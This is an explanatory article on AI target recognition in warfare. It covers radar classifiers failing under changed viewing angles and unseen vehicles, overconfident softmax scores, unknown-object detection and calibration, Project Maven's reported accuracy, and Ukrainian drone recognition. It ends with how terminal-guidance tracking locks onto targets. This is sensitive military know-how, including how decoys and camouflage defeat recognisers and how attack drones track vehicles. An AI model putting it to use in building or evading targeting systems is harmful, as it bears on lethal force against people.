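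Using more of the radar signal did help on new scenes. Most methods use only the strength of each echo, but the radar also records its phase, the position of the returning wave in its cycle. The two methods in the official baselines that use phase came second and third on new scenes, with 29.7% and 26.1%. They did worse than most when the angle changed. After training at 15 degrees, they averaged 28.3% and 21.8% at the steeper angles, against 43.1% for ConvNeXt. The dataset's creators attribute these weaker results to the sensitivity of phase to viewing angle. A developer who picked one of these methods to cope with new terrain would get a recogniser more sensitive to changes in the aircraft's flight path.

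## Vehicle types the model has never seen

In all of these tests, the training data included every vehicle type in the test images. Training data would not include a missile launcher that an opponent has just fielded, and a standard classifier would still label the launcher as a known type of vehicle.

### Why a classifier names a known type

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score *a* for each known class. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

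probability of class *k* = exp(*a*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

The sum runs over the known classes only. Their probabilities always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "something else".

Suppose a recogniser is trained on three vehicle types, and an image of a real tank scores 6 for tank, 2 for lorry and 1 for self-propelled gun. The softmax converts these scores into a 97.6% probability for "tank". A new launcher matches none of the three types well and scores 2, −2 and −3. Each score is 4 lower than the real tank's, but the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it also gives the launcher a 97.6% probability of being a tank.

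Developers can add a class called "other", but they have to fill it with examples. The network then learns what those examples look like, and a new launcher may not resemble them.

### A library with gaps

Shaya tested a milder version of the problem, in which a force's library of radar images covers most vehicles at the current viewing angle but lacks a few. Shaya trained each network on ATRNet-STAR images from two angles and tested it at the second. Thirty of the 40 vehicle types had 115 training images at each angle. The other ten had 230 images at the first angle and none at the second. Shaya repeated this with a different ten each time, until every type had gone once without training images at the second angle.

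For comparison, Shaya used networks trained on 230 images of each type, all from the first angle. The missing types had the same amount of training data in both set-ups, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the images of the other thirty types. The figures are percentages.

| Training angle of the missing types → test angle | Accuracy if no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types if the other thirty have them | Images of missing types that got the name of one of the thirty | Accuracy on the thirty |
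|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 26.4 | 85.6 |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 68.7 | 81.1 |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 89.5 | 68.6 |

At the 45-degree gap, adding test-angle images of 30 of the 40 vehicle types to the library cut accuracy on the other ten from 22.4% to 9.0%, and accuracy was 2.7% in the worst run. The networks misidentified 89.5% of the images of those ten types as one of the 30, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing among all 40.

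Shaya proposes that the networks learned to treat the look of the angle as a cue. Every training image taken at 60 degrees showed one of the thirty types, so the networks learned to favour those thirty whenever an image looked like a 60-degree view. The figures fit this explanation. The networks named one of the ten missing types for only 10.5% of the images, but when they did, they chose the right one about six times in seven. They could apparently still tell some of the missing vehicles apart, but rarely named them at that angle.

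A user might not notice the problem, because the network is right on 69% to 86% of images of the thirty library types and so seems to work at the new angle.

The experiment only approximates a new threat, because the network already had a label for each of the ten types and 230 images from another angle. It could therefore give the right answer, and sometimes did. An ordinary classifier has no label for a truly new vehicle, so it misnames every image of one. Shaya counted which names the networks gave but did not report confidence scores. The paper calls the errors confident misidentifications, but its results don't show whether a confidence check would have caught them.

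### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

Out-of-distribution detection adds such a check by scoring how familiar each image looks and comparing the score with a threshold. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Inkawhich, 2023), a US Air Force Research Laboratory paper, sets out the usual rule. If the score reaches the threshold, the system releases the classifier's answer. Otherwise it withholds the answer, and a human analyst can look at the image. Researchers call the combined task of naming known types and rejecting the rest open-set recognition.

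The simplest familiarity score is the highest softmax probability. It needs no change to the network, but it would not help in the example above, where the tank and the launcher both get 97.6%.

The energy score uses the overall level of the raw scores, which the softmax discards:

energy score = log Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ)

(Papers usually put a minus sign in front, so that low energy means familiar.) The tank gets 6.0 and the launcher 2.0, so a threshold of 4 would separate them. The threshold works only if unknown objects get low raw scores, which ordinary training does not ensure.

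Distance scores use an earlier stage of the network. Before it calculates the raw scores, the network reduces each image to a list of several hundred numbers, called features. Developers average the features of the training images of each class *c* to get a class mean μ, and then measure how far the features *z* of a new image are from the nearest mean:

distance = min over *c* of ‖*z* − μ(*c*)‖

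Suppose there are only two features, with tanks clustered around (2, 1) and lorries around (8, 1), and the classifier separates them by the first feature alone. A launcher at (1, 9) is further from the lorries on that feature than a typical tank is, so the classifier is very confident that it is a tank. The distance score would flag the launcher because it is 8.1 away from the tank mean. A modified tank at (2.5, 1.5) is only 0.7 away and would pass as an ordinary tank.

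Rainey and colleagues used a variant of this method. They scaled every feature list to the same length and measured the distance from a new image to its nearest, tenth-nearest or hundredth-nearest training image. This variant has less trouble with a class whose images form several separate clusters, because it does not rely on an average.

### Thresholds and measures

Developers usually set the threshold using images of known types that they held back from training. They might choose the score that 95% of those images exceed, so that the detector flags 5% of known vehicles as unknown. This requires no examples of unknown vehicles, but it doesn't control how many unknowns the detector catches. The share of known vehicles flagged also stays at 5% only as long as they look the way they did in the held-back images.

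Published figures often rely on a threshold that nobody could have set in the field. In *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), which identifies radio transmitters from their signals, one measure picks the threshold after the fact so that exactly 90% of the known test signals pass. Another measure corresponds to what a user would experience, because it fixes the threshold beforehand on data from the original receiver and then counts how many unknown transmitters get through.

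*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) also fixes the threshold in advance. The threshold is the value that best balances the share of known objects named correctly against the share of unknown objects rejected, with the two shares weighted by the numbers of known and unknown objects in the test set. In a war, nobody knows beforehand what share of the objects will be new, so the weights would be a guess.

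The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unknown one. A perfect detector gets 100% and random guessing gets 50%. A value below 50% means that unknown objects tend to get higher familiarity scores than known ones. AUROC is useful for comparing scores, but a commander can't tell from it how many unknowns will go undetected at a workload the analysts can handle.

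### Tests on radar images

Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, trained classifiers on two types of ship and treated a third as unknown. They used six pretrained networks and two public radar datasets, FUSARShip (resolution about 1.5 metres) and OpenSARShip (about 20 metres). The table gives the best network's AUROC, in per cent, for each case.

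| Dataset | Unknown type | Highest softmax probability | Distance to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 62.9 | 59.6 |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 42.1 | 66.3 |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 45.8 | 57.9 |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 75.0 | 82.9 |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 58.4 | 48.0 |

Distance worked better in four of the six cases, and Awais and colleagues recommend it as the main signal. But the results depend heavily on which type is unknown. Distance detected tankers well in one dataset and did no better than chance in the other. The figures are also too high to expect in practice, because they come from the best of six networks, and nobody could pick the best one for a ship type they had not yet seen.

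Good accuracy on known ships did not predict good detection of unknown ones. When cargo ships were held out of FUSARShip as the unknown type, the best classifier averaged 92.6% accuracy over the two remaining types, but the best AUROC for detecting cargo ships was 62.9%. The distance check was also poor at finding misclassified ships among the known types, with an AUROC between 42% and 57% within each dataset, so it doesn't replace a check on confidence.

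In each run, Inkawhich trained a classifier on seven of the ten MSTAR vehicle types, with a few labelled images of each, and used the other three types as unknowns. Inkawhich divided the classifier's raw outputs by 100 and took the highest softmax probability as the familiarity score. This score separated known from unknown types with an AUROC of 81.7% when the classifier had 25 training images per known type, but 54.1%, barely better than chance, when it had one.

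Inkawhich raised these figures somewhat with a technique called outlier exposure. The classifier also trained on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, nine in ten of them showing ship-like targets, and learned to give all seven types equal probability for these images. This raised the AUROC to 84.0% with 25 images per type and 56.0% with one. The technique helped much more with inputs that look nothing like a vehicle. The classifier had been more confident about random noise than about real vehicles (an AUROC of 21.3%), and outlier exposure raised the AUROC for noise to 99.5%.

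Inkawhich also used simulated vehicles as unknowns, on different simulated backgrounds. With outlier exposure and 25 images per type, the AUROC was 97.3% on roads but 87.2% on grass, which is also the background of the real MSTAR vehicles. The detector thus seems to have reacted partly to the ground. If so, a new launcher on familiar ground would be harder to detect than these figures suggest, and a familiar tank on new ground could set off a false alarm.

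A change of viewing angle has a similar effect. Inkawhich found that the scores of known vehicles at 30 degrees overlapped heavily with those of unknown vehicles at the usual angle. A threshold strict enough to flag most of the unknown vehicles would also flag most of the known ones at 30 degrees.

Rainey and colleagues measured how common these false alarms can be. They trained their networks on simulated images with added noise and set the threshold to flag about 1% of such images. They then ran real MSTAR images of the same ten vehicles through four of the networks. At the usual angles, the detector flagged 16% to 32% of the images, although the networks correctly named 52% to 78% of the flagged ones. At about 30 degrees, it flagged 82% to 96%. For one network, it flagged 96% of the 30-degree images, but the network still named 81% of them correctly. The 30-degree test had only 114 images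 of two vehicle types.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that the detector's output is not a good substitute for measuring whether the classifier works. The output measures how unusual an image is, and a network can often classify unusual images correctly. Analysts who received every flagged image would therefore review many that the network had already got right.

The choice of network matters as much as the choice of score, because a distance score can detect new objects only if the network's features place them away from known ones. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared scores on ordinary images using three pretrained networks. The nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 52.6% with ResNet-50, an older network, and 88.0% with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

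### Variants and other near-unknowns

New enemy equipment is rarely entirely new. A new launcher may sit on an old lorry chassis, and a new tank may be an old tank with a different turret. These vehicles are the hardest to flag as unknown because most of the features the network uses to recognise the old vehicle are still there.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) studied this with photographs of birds, where the unknown kinds closely resemble the known ones. At its default threshold, the softmax score rejected 24% of the known birds and accepted 16% of the unknown ones as known kinds. The energy score rejected only 15% of the known birds but accepted 32% of the unknown ones. Among the images on which the classifier was most confident, where an operator is least likely to question an error, the softmax score accepted 44% of the unknown birds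 and the energy score 62%.

How well a score detects unknown classes can depend heavily on how close they are to the known ones. In *TriScore* (2026), the energy score had an AUROC of 97.8% for handwritten digits missing from training and 73.7% for unknown kinds of object in a large set of small photographs.

For radar, *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) comes close to testing variants. The researchers trained a network on some individual T-72 tanks and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles and tested it on others with different serial numbers. Accuracy was 90.5% on the vehicles in the training set and 84.1% on the others. Adding a training term that pulls images of the same type closer together raised these figures to 96.2% and 89.8%.

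This counts as success if the user wants every T-72 called a T-72. But the user may want a variant with a new weapon or armour to be flagged instead, which the test did not cover. The two aims conflict because training that pulls all T-72s together would probably also pull in the modified one, making a distance score less likely to flag it. Developers have to decide which differences matter for each vehicle and label those separately.

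### A thousand detections

Suppose a recogniser reports 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are known types and 100 are unknown. An out-of-distribution detector flags 5% of the known vehicles and 60% of the unknown ones, so it sends 105 vehicles to analysts, 45 known and 60 unknown. The other 40 unknown vehicles are labelled as known types. These errors make up about 4.5% of the 895 labels the system releases, in addition to the ordinary mistakes among known vehicles.

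This hypothetical detector is better than the ones in the radar tests. If the familiarity scores of known and unknown vehicles follow bell curves of equal width, catching 60% of unknowns with 5% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 91%. At the 84% that Inkawhich reached on unknown MSTAR vehicles, the detector would catch about 41 of the 100 unknown vehicles at the same false-alarm rate. At 87.9%, the best ship result, it would catch about half.

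The workload also depends on conditions. If the aircraft moves to a new area and the detector starts flagging a quarter of the known vehicles, analysts get 225 false alarms instead of 45. Raising the tolerance reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unknown vehicles. A sudden rise in flags might be a useful warning, but this detector scores one image at a time, and detecting the rise requires drift statistics over many inputs.

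An average of 60% also hides differences between vehicle types. The 100 unknown vehicles might all be the same new launcher. The detector may flag nearly all of them if the launcher looks very unlike anything in the library, but almost none if it resembles a common lorry. In the second case, the misses all fall on one vehicle type, and a whole class of weapon is missing from the force's picture of the battlefield.

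### Deferring when the angle is unfamiliar

Shaya's rule is to defer to an analyst when the library has no image of a candidate type from a similar angle. The rule is easy to adopt and needs no new network, but Shaya has not tested it, and its value depends on what counts as a candidate.

If the system checks only the type that the classifier named, the rule withholds mostly correct answers and releases the errors it was meant to stop. Suppose there are 1,000 images at 60 degrees, spread evenly over the 40 types, and ten types are missing from the library at that angle, as in Shaya's experiment. Of the 250 images of missing types, the classifier gives about 224 the name of a type that the library does have at 60 degrees, so the gap is zero and the system releases the wrong name. About 26 images get the name of a missing type, and the system defers those, although 22 or 23 of the names are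 correct.

Checking all 40 types instead would make the system defer all 1,000 images, because ten types always have a large gap at this angle. That would catch all 224 errors, but it would also defer the 750 images of library types, on which the classifier is right 69% of the time. A workable version has to fall somewhere in between, for example by checking only the types that intelligence reports place in the area. This could be a sensible safeguard for a force with a few known gaps.

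The rule can't catch a vehicle that is missing from the library, because the system has no entry to measure a gap from. Unfamiliar ground, or a new vehicle seen from a familiar angle, won't trigger it either. The cut-off is also uncertain and may be well below 15 degrees, the smallest gap Shaya tested.

Deferral also assumes that the analyst can do better than the network. The analyst probably can if the image shows a familiar tank at an odd angle. The analyst may not be able to identify a new launcher either, but can at least report it as unknown and ask for other images.

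### Adding a new type from a few images

Once a force has some images of a new vehicle, it can add the type to the recogniser. It may have only five or ten, so researchers study ways to train a model on so few examples per class, known as "few-shot" learning. The usual approach is to train a small classifier on features from a pretrained network.

Inkawhich pretrained such a network on the same 100,000 radar images, none of which showed MSTAR vehicles. With one labelled image of each of the ten MSTAR types, its accuracy was 28%. This rose to 59% with five images of each, 75% with ten and 91% with 25. A network trained only on the labelled images reached 47% with five and 85% with 25. Features learned mostly from images of ships therefore helped the network recognise tanks. At a 30-degree angle, accuracy on four types was 65% with five images of each and 82% with 25.

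ATRNet-STAR is harder because it has 40 vehicle types, many of them similar. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) fine-tuned several pretrained networks on it and used its standard test, which has familiar scenes and angles. With ten images per type, a version of SARATR-X reached 13% accuracy and DINOv2, a network pretrained on photographs, reached 15%. With 100 images per type they reached 52% and 62%, and with all the data about 98% and 99%. The best network, a version of DINOv2 from the Air Force Research Laboratory, reached 52% with ten images per type and 83% with 100. If its pretraining images resembled the test vehicles, some of that lead would not carry over to a new launcher.

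In these tests, every type had equally few images. A force in the field would instead be adding one type with few images to many types with plenty. If developers retrain the network only on the new images, it tends to lose accuracy on the old types, an effect called forgetting. If they retrain it on everything, the few new images have little influence, and the network may rarely label anything as the new type. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) uses a more realistic set-up with 24 radar classes, in which a network first learns a base set and then learns new aircraft types one at a time, including the A-10, the B-52 and the C-130.

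Developers can avoid retraining by leaving the network as it is and comparing each image with stored images of every type, old and new. To add a vehicle, they only need to store its images. This method is less accurate, however. With ten images per type, its accuracy on ATRNet-STAR was 8% to 9% with DINOv2 and SARATR-X, and 44% with the best network.

The few images of a new vehicle will probably come from one or two flights, at one angle and over one kind of ground, while older types have images from many flights. Shaya's experiment tested this kind of partial library, so it is a better model of a threat that a force has imaged once than of one it has never seen. Even with 230 training images of the vehicle, accuracy was only 9.0% when the training and test angles differed by 45 degrees, and in most of the errors the model mistook the vehicle for one with better coverage. A few images from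 a second angle may therefore help more than many additional images from the first.

Few-shot learning also can't start until someone has noticed the new vehicle and labelled its images correctly. If the recogniser has been classifying the launcher as a lorry, an analyst first has to find the mislabelled images in the archive.

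## Image recognition in field use: a US Air Force test, Maven and Ukraine

Outside researchers can rerun experiments on public radar datasets, but they can't check most of the recognition software that armed forces use because the images and test reports are secret. The public gets a few percentages from officials, developers and journalists, usually with little explanation of how they were measured. These figures suggest the same weaknesses as the radar experiments, but often don't show exactly what went wrong.

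### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence and surveillance officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time on the second sensor's data, although it estimated its accuracy at 90%.

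The original Defense One report describes the missile as "surface-to-surface" and is the better source on this point. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls it "surface-to-air", possibly because Defense One later mentions surface-to-air missiles as an example of something that is hard to photograph.

The public account of the test consists of a few remarks by one general. Defense One does not name the program or give the sensor type, the number of images, or the rule for counting an answer as right. It is also unclear whether 90% was the average confidence or a typical value. A 2026 Air Force Times article describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One mentions only a test, not field use.

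The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell which change caused the failure. Either the angle or the number of missiles could have been enough on its own. In Shaya's radar experiments, networks trained at 15 degrees and tested at 60 degrees were right 22% of the time, although they had to choose among 40 vehicle types. If the Air Force's program had learned that every image contains exactly one missile, it would find only a quarter of the missiles in images that showed four, even if the new angle caused no trouble.

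Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Defense One connects the failure to what Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls brittleness, meaning that an algorithm cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She says this happens when too much of the training data comes from one type of sensor or one vantage point.

### Confidence and calibration

Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence than by its low accuracy. An operator can get some use out of a program that is right a quarter of the time if its confidence is higher when it is right, but this program's confidence did not help operators tell correct answers from errors.

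A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. For every confidence level *c*,

P(answer is right, given confidence *c*) = *c*

To check this, testers need images with known answers. They group the model's answers by confidence and count how many in each group are right. The figures in this table are invented, but the bottom row matches Simpson's.

| Stated confidence | Detections | Right on old data | Right on new data |
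|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 10 (10%) |
| 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 16 (16%) |
| 95% | 800 | 760 (95%) | 224 (28%) |
| Average 90% | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 250 (25%) |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of detections in each group:

calibration error = Σ (detections in group / all detections) × |accuracy − confidence|

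The gap between the program's confidence and its accuracy is zero on the old data and 65 percentage points on the new data. An operator would see no difference, because the program reports the same confidences both times. If the software displays only detections above 90% confidence, the operator sees 800 detections in either case, of which 40 are wrong on the old data and 576 are wrong on the new data.

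Developers often correct a model's confidence with temperature scaling. They divide its raw scores by a constant before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities, choosing the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on held-back images. This doesn't protect against new objects. In the earlier example, a real tank and an unknown launcher both got a 97.6% probability of being a tank. Dividing all scores by 2 lowers both to 82%. That may be the right figure for old images that look like the tank, but the recogniser is wrong about the launcher every time.

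Calibration can also fail when every object is of a known type, because a calibration check averages over the test images and can hide a small group on which the model does badly. Suppose that, of the old detections the model made with 95% confidence, 98.5% are oblique views, of which 96% are right, and 1.5% are overhead views, of which 28% are right. About 95% are right overall, so the model passes the check. If the aircraft then flies directly over its targets, every detection is an overhead view and only 28% of those made with 95% confidence are right, even though the model and the correct answer for each image are unchanged.

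The request-sorting software that Priye and colleagues tested in 2026 likewise fell well short of its precision target once the mix of requests changed.

Testers can recalibrate the model if they have labelled images from the new conditions. In the table, they would change the confidence of the 95% group to 28%. The confidences would then match the model's accuracy, and the operator would know not to rely on the program, but no group of detections would be right more than 28% of the time. The developers would have to train the model on views from above to make it recognise missiles from that angle.

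Simpson was therefore probably right that better training data would have raised the accuracy. But the training data explain the model's confidence less fully, because no training set covers every view, and ordinary training does nothing to make a model less confident about views missing from the set.

### What Maven is

Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, was first meant to automate the analysis of drone video, according to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, because the military had far more footage than its analysts could watch. The name now refers both to a set of recognition models that find and label objects in images and video, and to Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by Palantir. The US has used the platform in several operations, including the 2026 war with Iran.

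*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the recognition models and the platform work together. A model finds a possible target in a satellite image or live drone video, and the platform shows it to the user in a yellow box. Analysts review the label. The user can then compare the aircraft or other weapons in the area by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order an attack from the same screen. The platform also combines many other kinds of data, and the version used by Central Command, which covers the Middle East, had 179 data sources in 2024. Whether a strike hits the right target therefore depends on more than the accuracy of the recognition models.

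Maven's first models did poorly. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven, describes how the team sent its software to special forces in Somalia in 2017. The troops found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later got some value from it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong.

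A press report from December 2017, copied on the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017), gives higher accuracy figures for what was apparently the same project. In a trial with video from a small drone in the Middle East, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days. A little over a week into the trial, after a handful of updates, its accuracy had risen to about 80%. These figures do not necessarily conflict with those in Manson's book, because the report may use a different measure. The rise doesn't show that the software had improved in general, since updates made during a week over one area may mostly help in that area. Maven later moved from desert settings to the South China Sea, as The Wire China notes in an interview with Manson, and tuning a model to recognize cars on sand does little to prepare it for that setting.

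### The 60% figure

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg in 2024, and other outlets have repeated them in different forms. York (2024), in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results*, reports that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time using various types of images, while Maven was closer to 60%, or 30% in snow. Air Force Times presents the figures as Pentagon data on identifying "objects" and gives the lowest as below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. York's version is earlier and more specific, so the figures probably refer to tanks, and the lowest one to tanks in snow.

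Neither account says how many images the test behind the figures used, which sensors were involved, or whether the soldiers and the software worked on the same pictures. The secrecy around Maven helps explain this. Kraus notes that the programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Manson said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, an early user, gave her an unclassified demonstration of the platform before her magazine article on it. The figures may come from the same corps, but this is a guess.

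Three gaps make the figures hard to use:

- "Identifies a tank 60% of the time" could be recall, meaning that the software finds 60 of every 100 tanks. It could also mean that the software has already found a vehicle and names it correctly 60% of the time.
- There is no figure for false alarms. A model that finds 60 tanks and also flags 20 rocks is useful, but one that finds 60 tanks and flags 2,000 rocks may not be.
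- There is no figure for soldiers in snow. If they also fell from 84% to, say, 50%, much of the drop would be due to images that are hard for anyone.

A model that is less accurate than a person can still find more tanks because it can search more images. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 tanks are spread evenly over 1,000 images and the analysts have time to review 100 images. They will see about 10 tanks and recognise 8. If 60% is Maven's recall, meaning the share of tanks it detects, the software will flag 60 tanks, or 30 in snow, and the analysts can spend their time checking what it flags.

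But analysts who look only at flagged images never see what the software missed, which in snow would be 70 of the 100 tanks. The missed tanks are also likely to be the ones that snow or camouflage hides best. A commander could wrongly conclude that an area is empty because the software failed to detect the tanks there.

Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which draws on interviews with the corps and its contractors. The soldiers told the developers and worked with them to improve it in different conditions. In other cases, operators who noticed a loss of accuracy switched algorithms off. The corps and its contractors developed and tested software in 90-day cycles tied to military exercises. Company engineers worked next to the soldiers, and another contractor tested continuously.

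This is good evidence that Maven's accuracy varied with conditions in use, and that close contact between users and developers helped. It is weaker evidence that users can catch such failures in general. Soldiers can notice when Maven draws a box around a rock, but they won't know it has missed a tank unless they find the tank some other way.

The quality of human review also depends on the time available for it. Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000, and that army leaders hope units will eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. According to Kraus, one officer described his work with the software to Manson as "Accept. Accept. Accept." In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson said that the process now moves so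 fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Hurried reviewers are more likely to accept a high-confidence label without checking it, and bad calibration does the most harm when they do.

The main public accounts of Maven give no accuracy figures from after 2024. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over the imagery side of Maven in 2023, claims "high accuracy" on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, and CSIS reports that performance has "improved dramatically" since the 2023–2024 exercises, but neither account gives a figure. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, an official measures the programme's progress by the models' speed, citing an 80% improvement in delay over one year. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes an NGA accreditation scheme that evaluates the accuracy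 and reliability of such models. The agency may therefore have good recent data on Maven that outsiders can't use.

Maven's developers have had more than two years to retrain their models since the Bloomberg report, so 60% is not a fair estimate of its accuracy today. But the claims about speed are not evidence that the problem with snow has been fixed.

### What changes for recognition software in Ukraine

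Ukrainian developers have described their work in more detail than the Pentagon has. The fullest account is CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers the war through 2024 and draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

A case from Ukraine shows how a change in the fighting can make a good model much less useful. In 2022, a group of volunteers that later became the Avengers team at Ukraine's defence ministry collected footage from fixed cameras along main roads, labelled the Russian vehicles in it and trained models to recognise them. Then Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, and in most areas their vehicles stopped driving freely along roads. The team switched to drone footage, where the angle, resolution and apparent size of a vehicle vary much more.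 The old models would still have scored well in a test on road footage held back from training.

Camouflage hides the shapes and colours that the software learned to recognise, so the software can miss a real vehicle. Decoys can instead make it detect a weapon that isn't there. CSIS reports that both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. A good decoy has the features that the software associates with a real weapon, so the software may give an image the same confidence score as it would have before decoys were used, even though the image is now less likely to show a real target.

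Seasons change how both a vehicle and its background look. Snow can cover both, and a vehicle that stands out in a bare field in March may be hidden by leaves in June. CSIS also lists fog, rain and darkness among the conditions that make ordinary and infrared cameras less effective.

If jamming breaks the link between a drone and its operator, software at the base gets no pictures, so the recognition model has to run on the drone's own small computer. Jamming could also bias the training data. A drone that loses its link and crashes may send back no footage of the place where it was jammed. Because jammers often protect the most valuable equipment, developers would then have the fewest images of the most important targets. This would be a case of data missing not at random, though CSIS does not report on it.

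### Collecting data and retraining

The Avengers team responded to these changes by building a large shared dataset. It wrote labelling rules that cover each image's resolution and season, so that developers can select the footage they need. A drone manufacturer can request footage from a certain altitude and type of camera and train its model on it inside the ministry's secure system. This brings the training distribution P closer to the field distribution Q before the drone flies.

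The team also keeps a separate validation set that shares no content with the training data. For a given tank, it includes images with different paint colours, camouflage and anti-drone nets, and images of the tank hidden in bushes. This is a much better test than a random split like the one in ATRNet-STAR's standard test, but the team can include only the kinds of concealment it already knows about.

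Ukrainian developers prefer several small models, each for one kind of footage, to one large model for everything. CSIS reports that the small models are more accurate on drone footage and run on cheap chips. They are probably also quicker to retrain. However, somebody has to choose the right model for the conditions, and a specialised model may do badly if the conditions change during a flight.

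Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates all the stations remotely. This is fast compared with the development of most military equipment, but for that week the new drone is an unknown class. Images may take longer to collect than sounds, because a vehicle can stay hidden, while a drone flying overhead always makes noise.

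CSIS describes continual retraining on new battlefield footage as the main answer to decoys and camouflage. Such retraining can only use images of vehicles that somebody has found and labelled. If neither the software nor an analyst notices a well-hidden vehicle, its image may be left out of the dataset or even included as an example of empty ground. Developers can reduce this problem by labelling the vehicle in old footage once another source has revealed where it was.

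The evidence on how well this works is mixed. CSIS states that recognition software can identify decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but elsewhere in the same study it states that both confound software and human operators. It gives no test results to settle the matter. It reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions, so combat conditions seem to halve the range.

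Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a less favourable estimate. He told Military Times, in the 2026 article that Air Force Times carried, that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged, though it works well in large offensives against targets that are not camouflaged. He gave no details of how his company measured the share captured, but he sells drones with automatic targeting, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

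American support for Ukraine shows that imperfect recognition can be valuable when people check the results. From May 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets and passed their locations to the Ukrainians. Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These numbers measure output, not accuracy, because they exclude the wrong detections that analysts threw out and the targets that Maven missed.

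### Why better guidance is not better recognition

The strongest evidence that AI works on the Ukrainian battlefield is for navigation rather than target recognition. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. If this is right, the software has helped greatly in the same jamming, bad weather and camouflage that hamper recognition.

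The figures come from interviews rather than a trial. CSIS states that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but it does not publish the number of missions or a comparison of similar targets. Some of those companies may sell the equipment. Front-line operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time without the equipment, so the gain for them would be much smaller. "Success" is also fairly loosely defined, because the drone usually hits the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. A large improvement is still plausible, because several interviewees reported it and the mechanism fits the problem well.

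Small attack drones are hard to fly by hand. The video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a vehicle moving at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres. Near the target, a jammer may cut the link altogether. Guidance software on the drone avoids both problems by taking over for the final approach. The usual sequence is:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and decides to attack it.
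2. The pilot locks the software onto the target, for example by flipping a switch that puts a square around it.
3. The software follows the contents of the square from one video frame to the next.
4. It steers the drone towards the square, with or without a link to the pilot.

In the third step, the software only has to find the same object again. A simple tracker copies the pixels in the square, searches for the closest match nearby in the next frame, moves the square there and repeats. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle moving at 80 km/h travels about 75 centimetres between frames, so it looks almost the same each time. The software doesn't need to have seen that type of vehicle in training, because it compares the target with its own image from a moment earlier, in the same light, snow and camouflage. Tracking can still fail, for instance if the vehicle drives behind a building or next to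 a similar vehicle, but a change of season or a new type of launcher matters much less.

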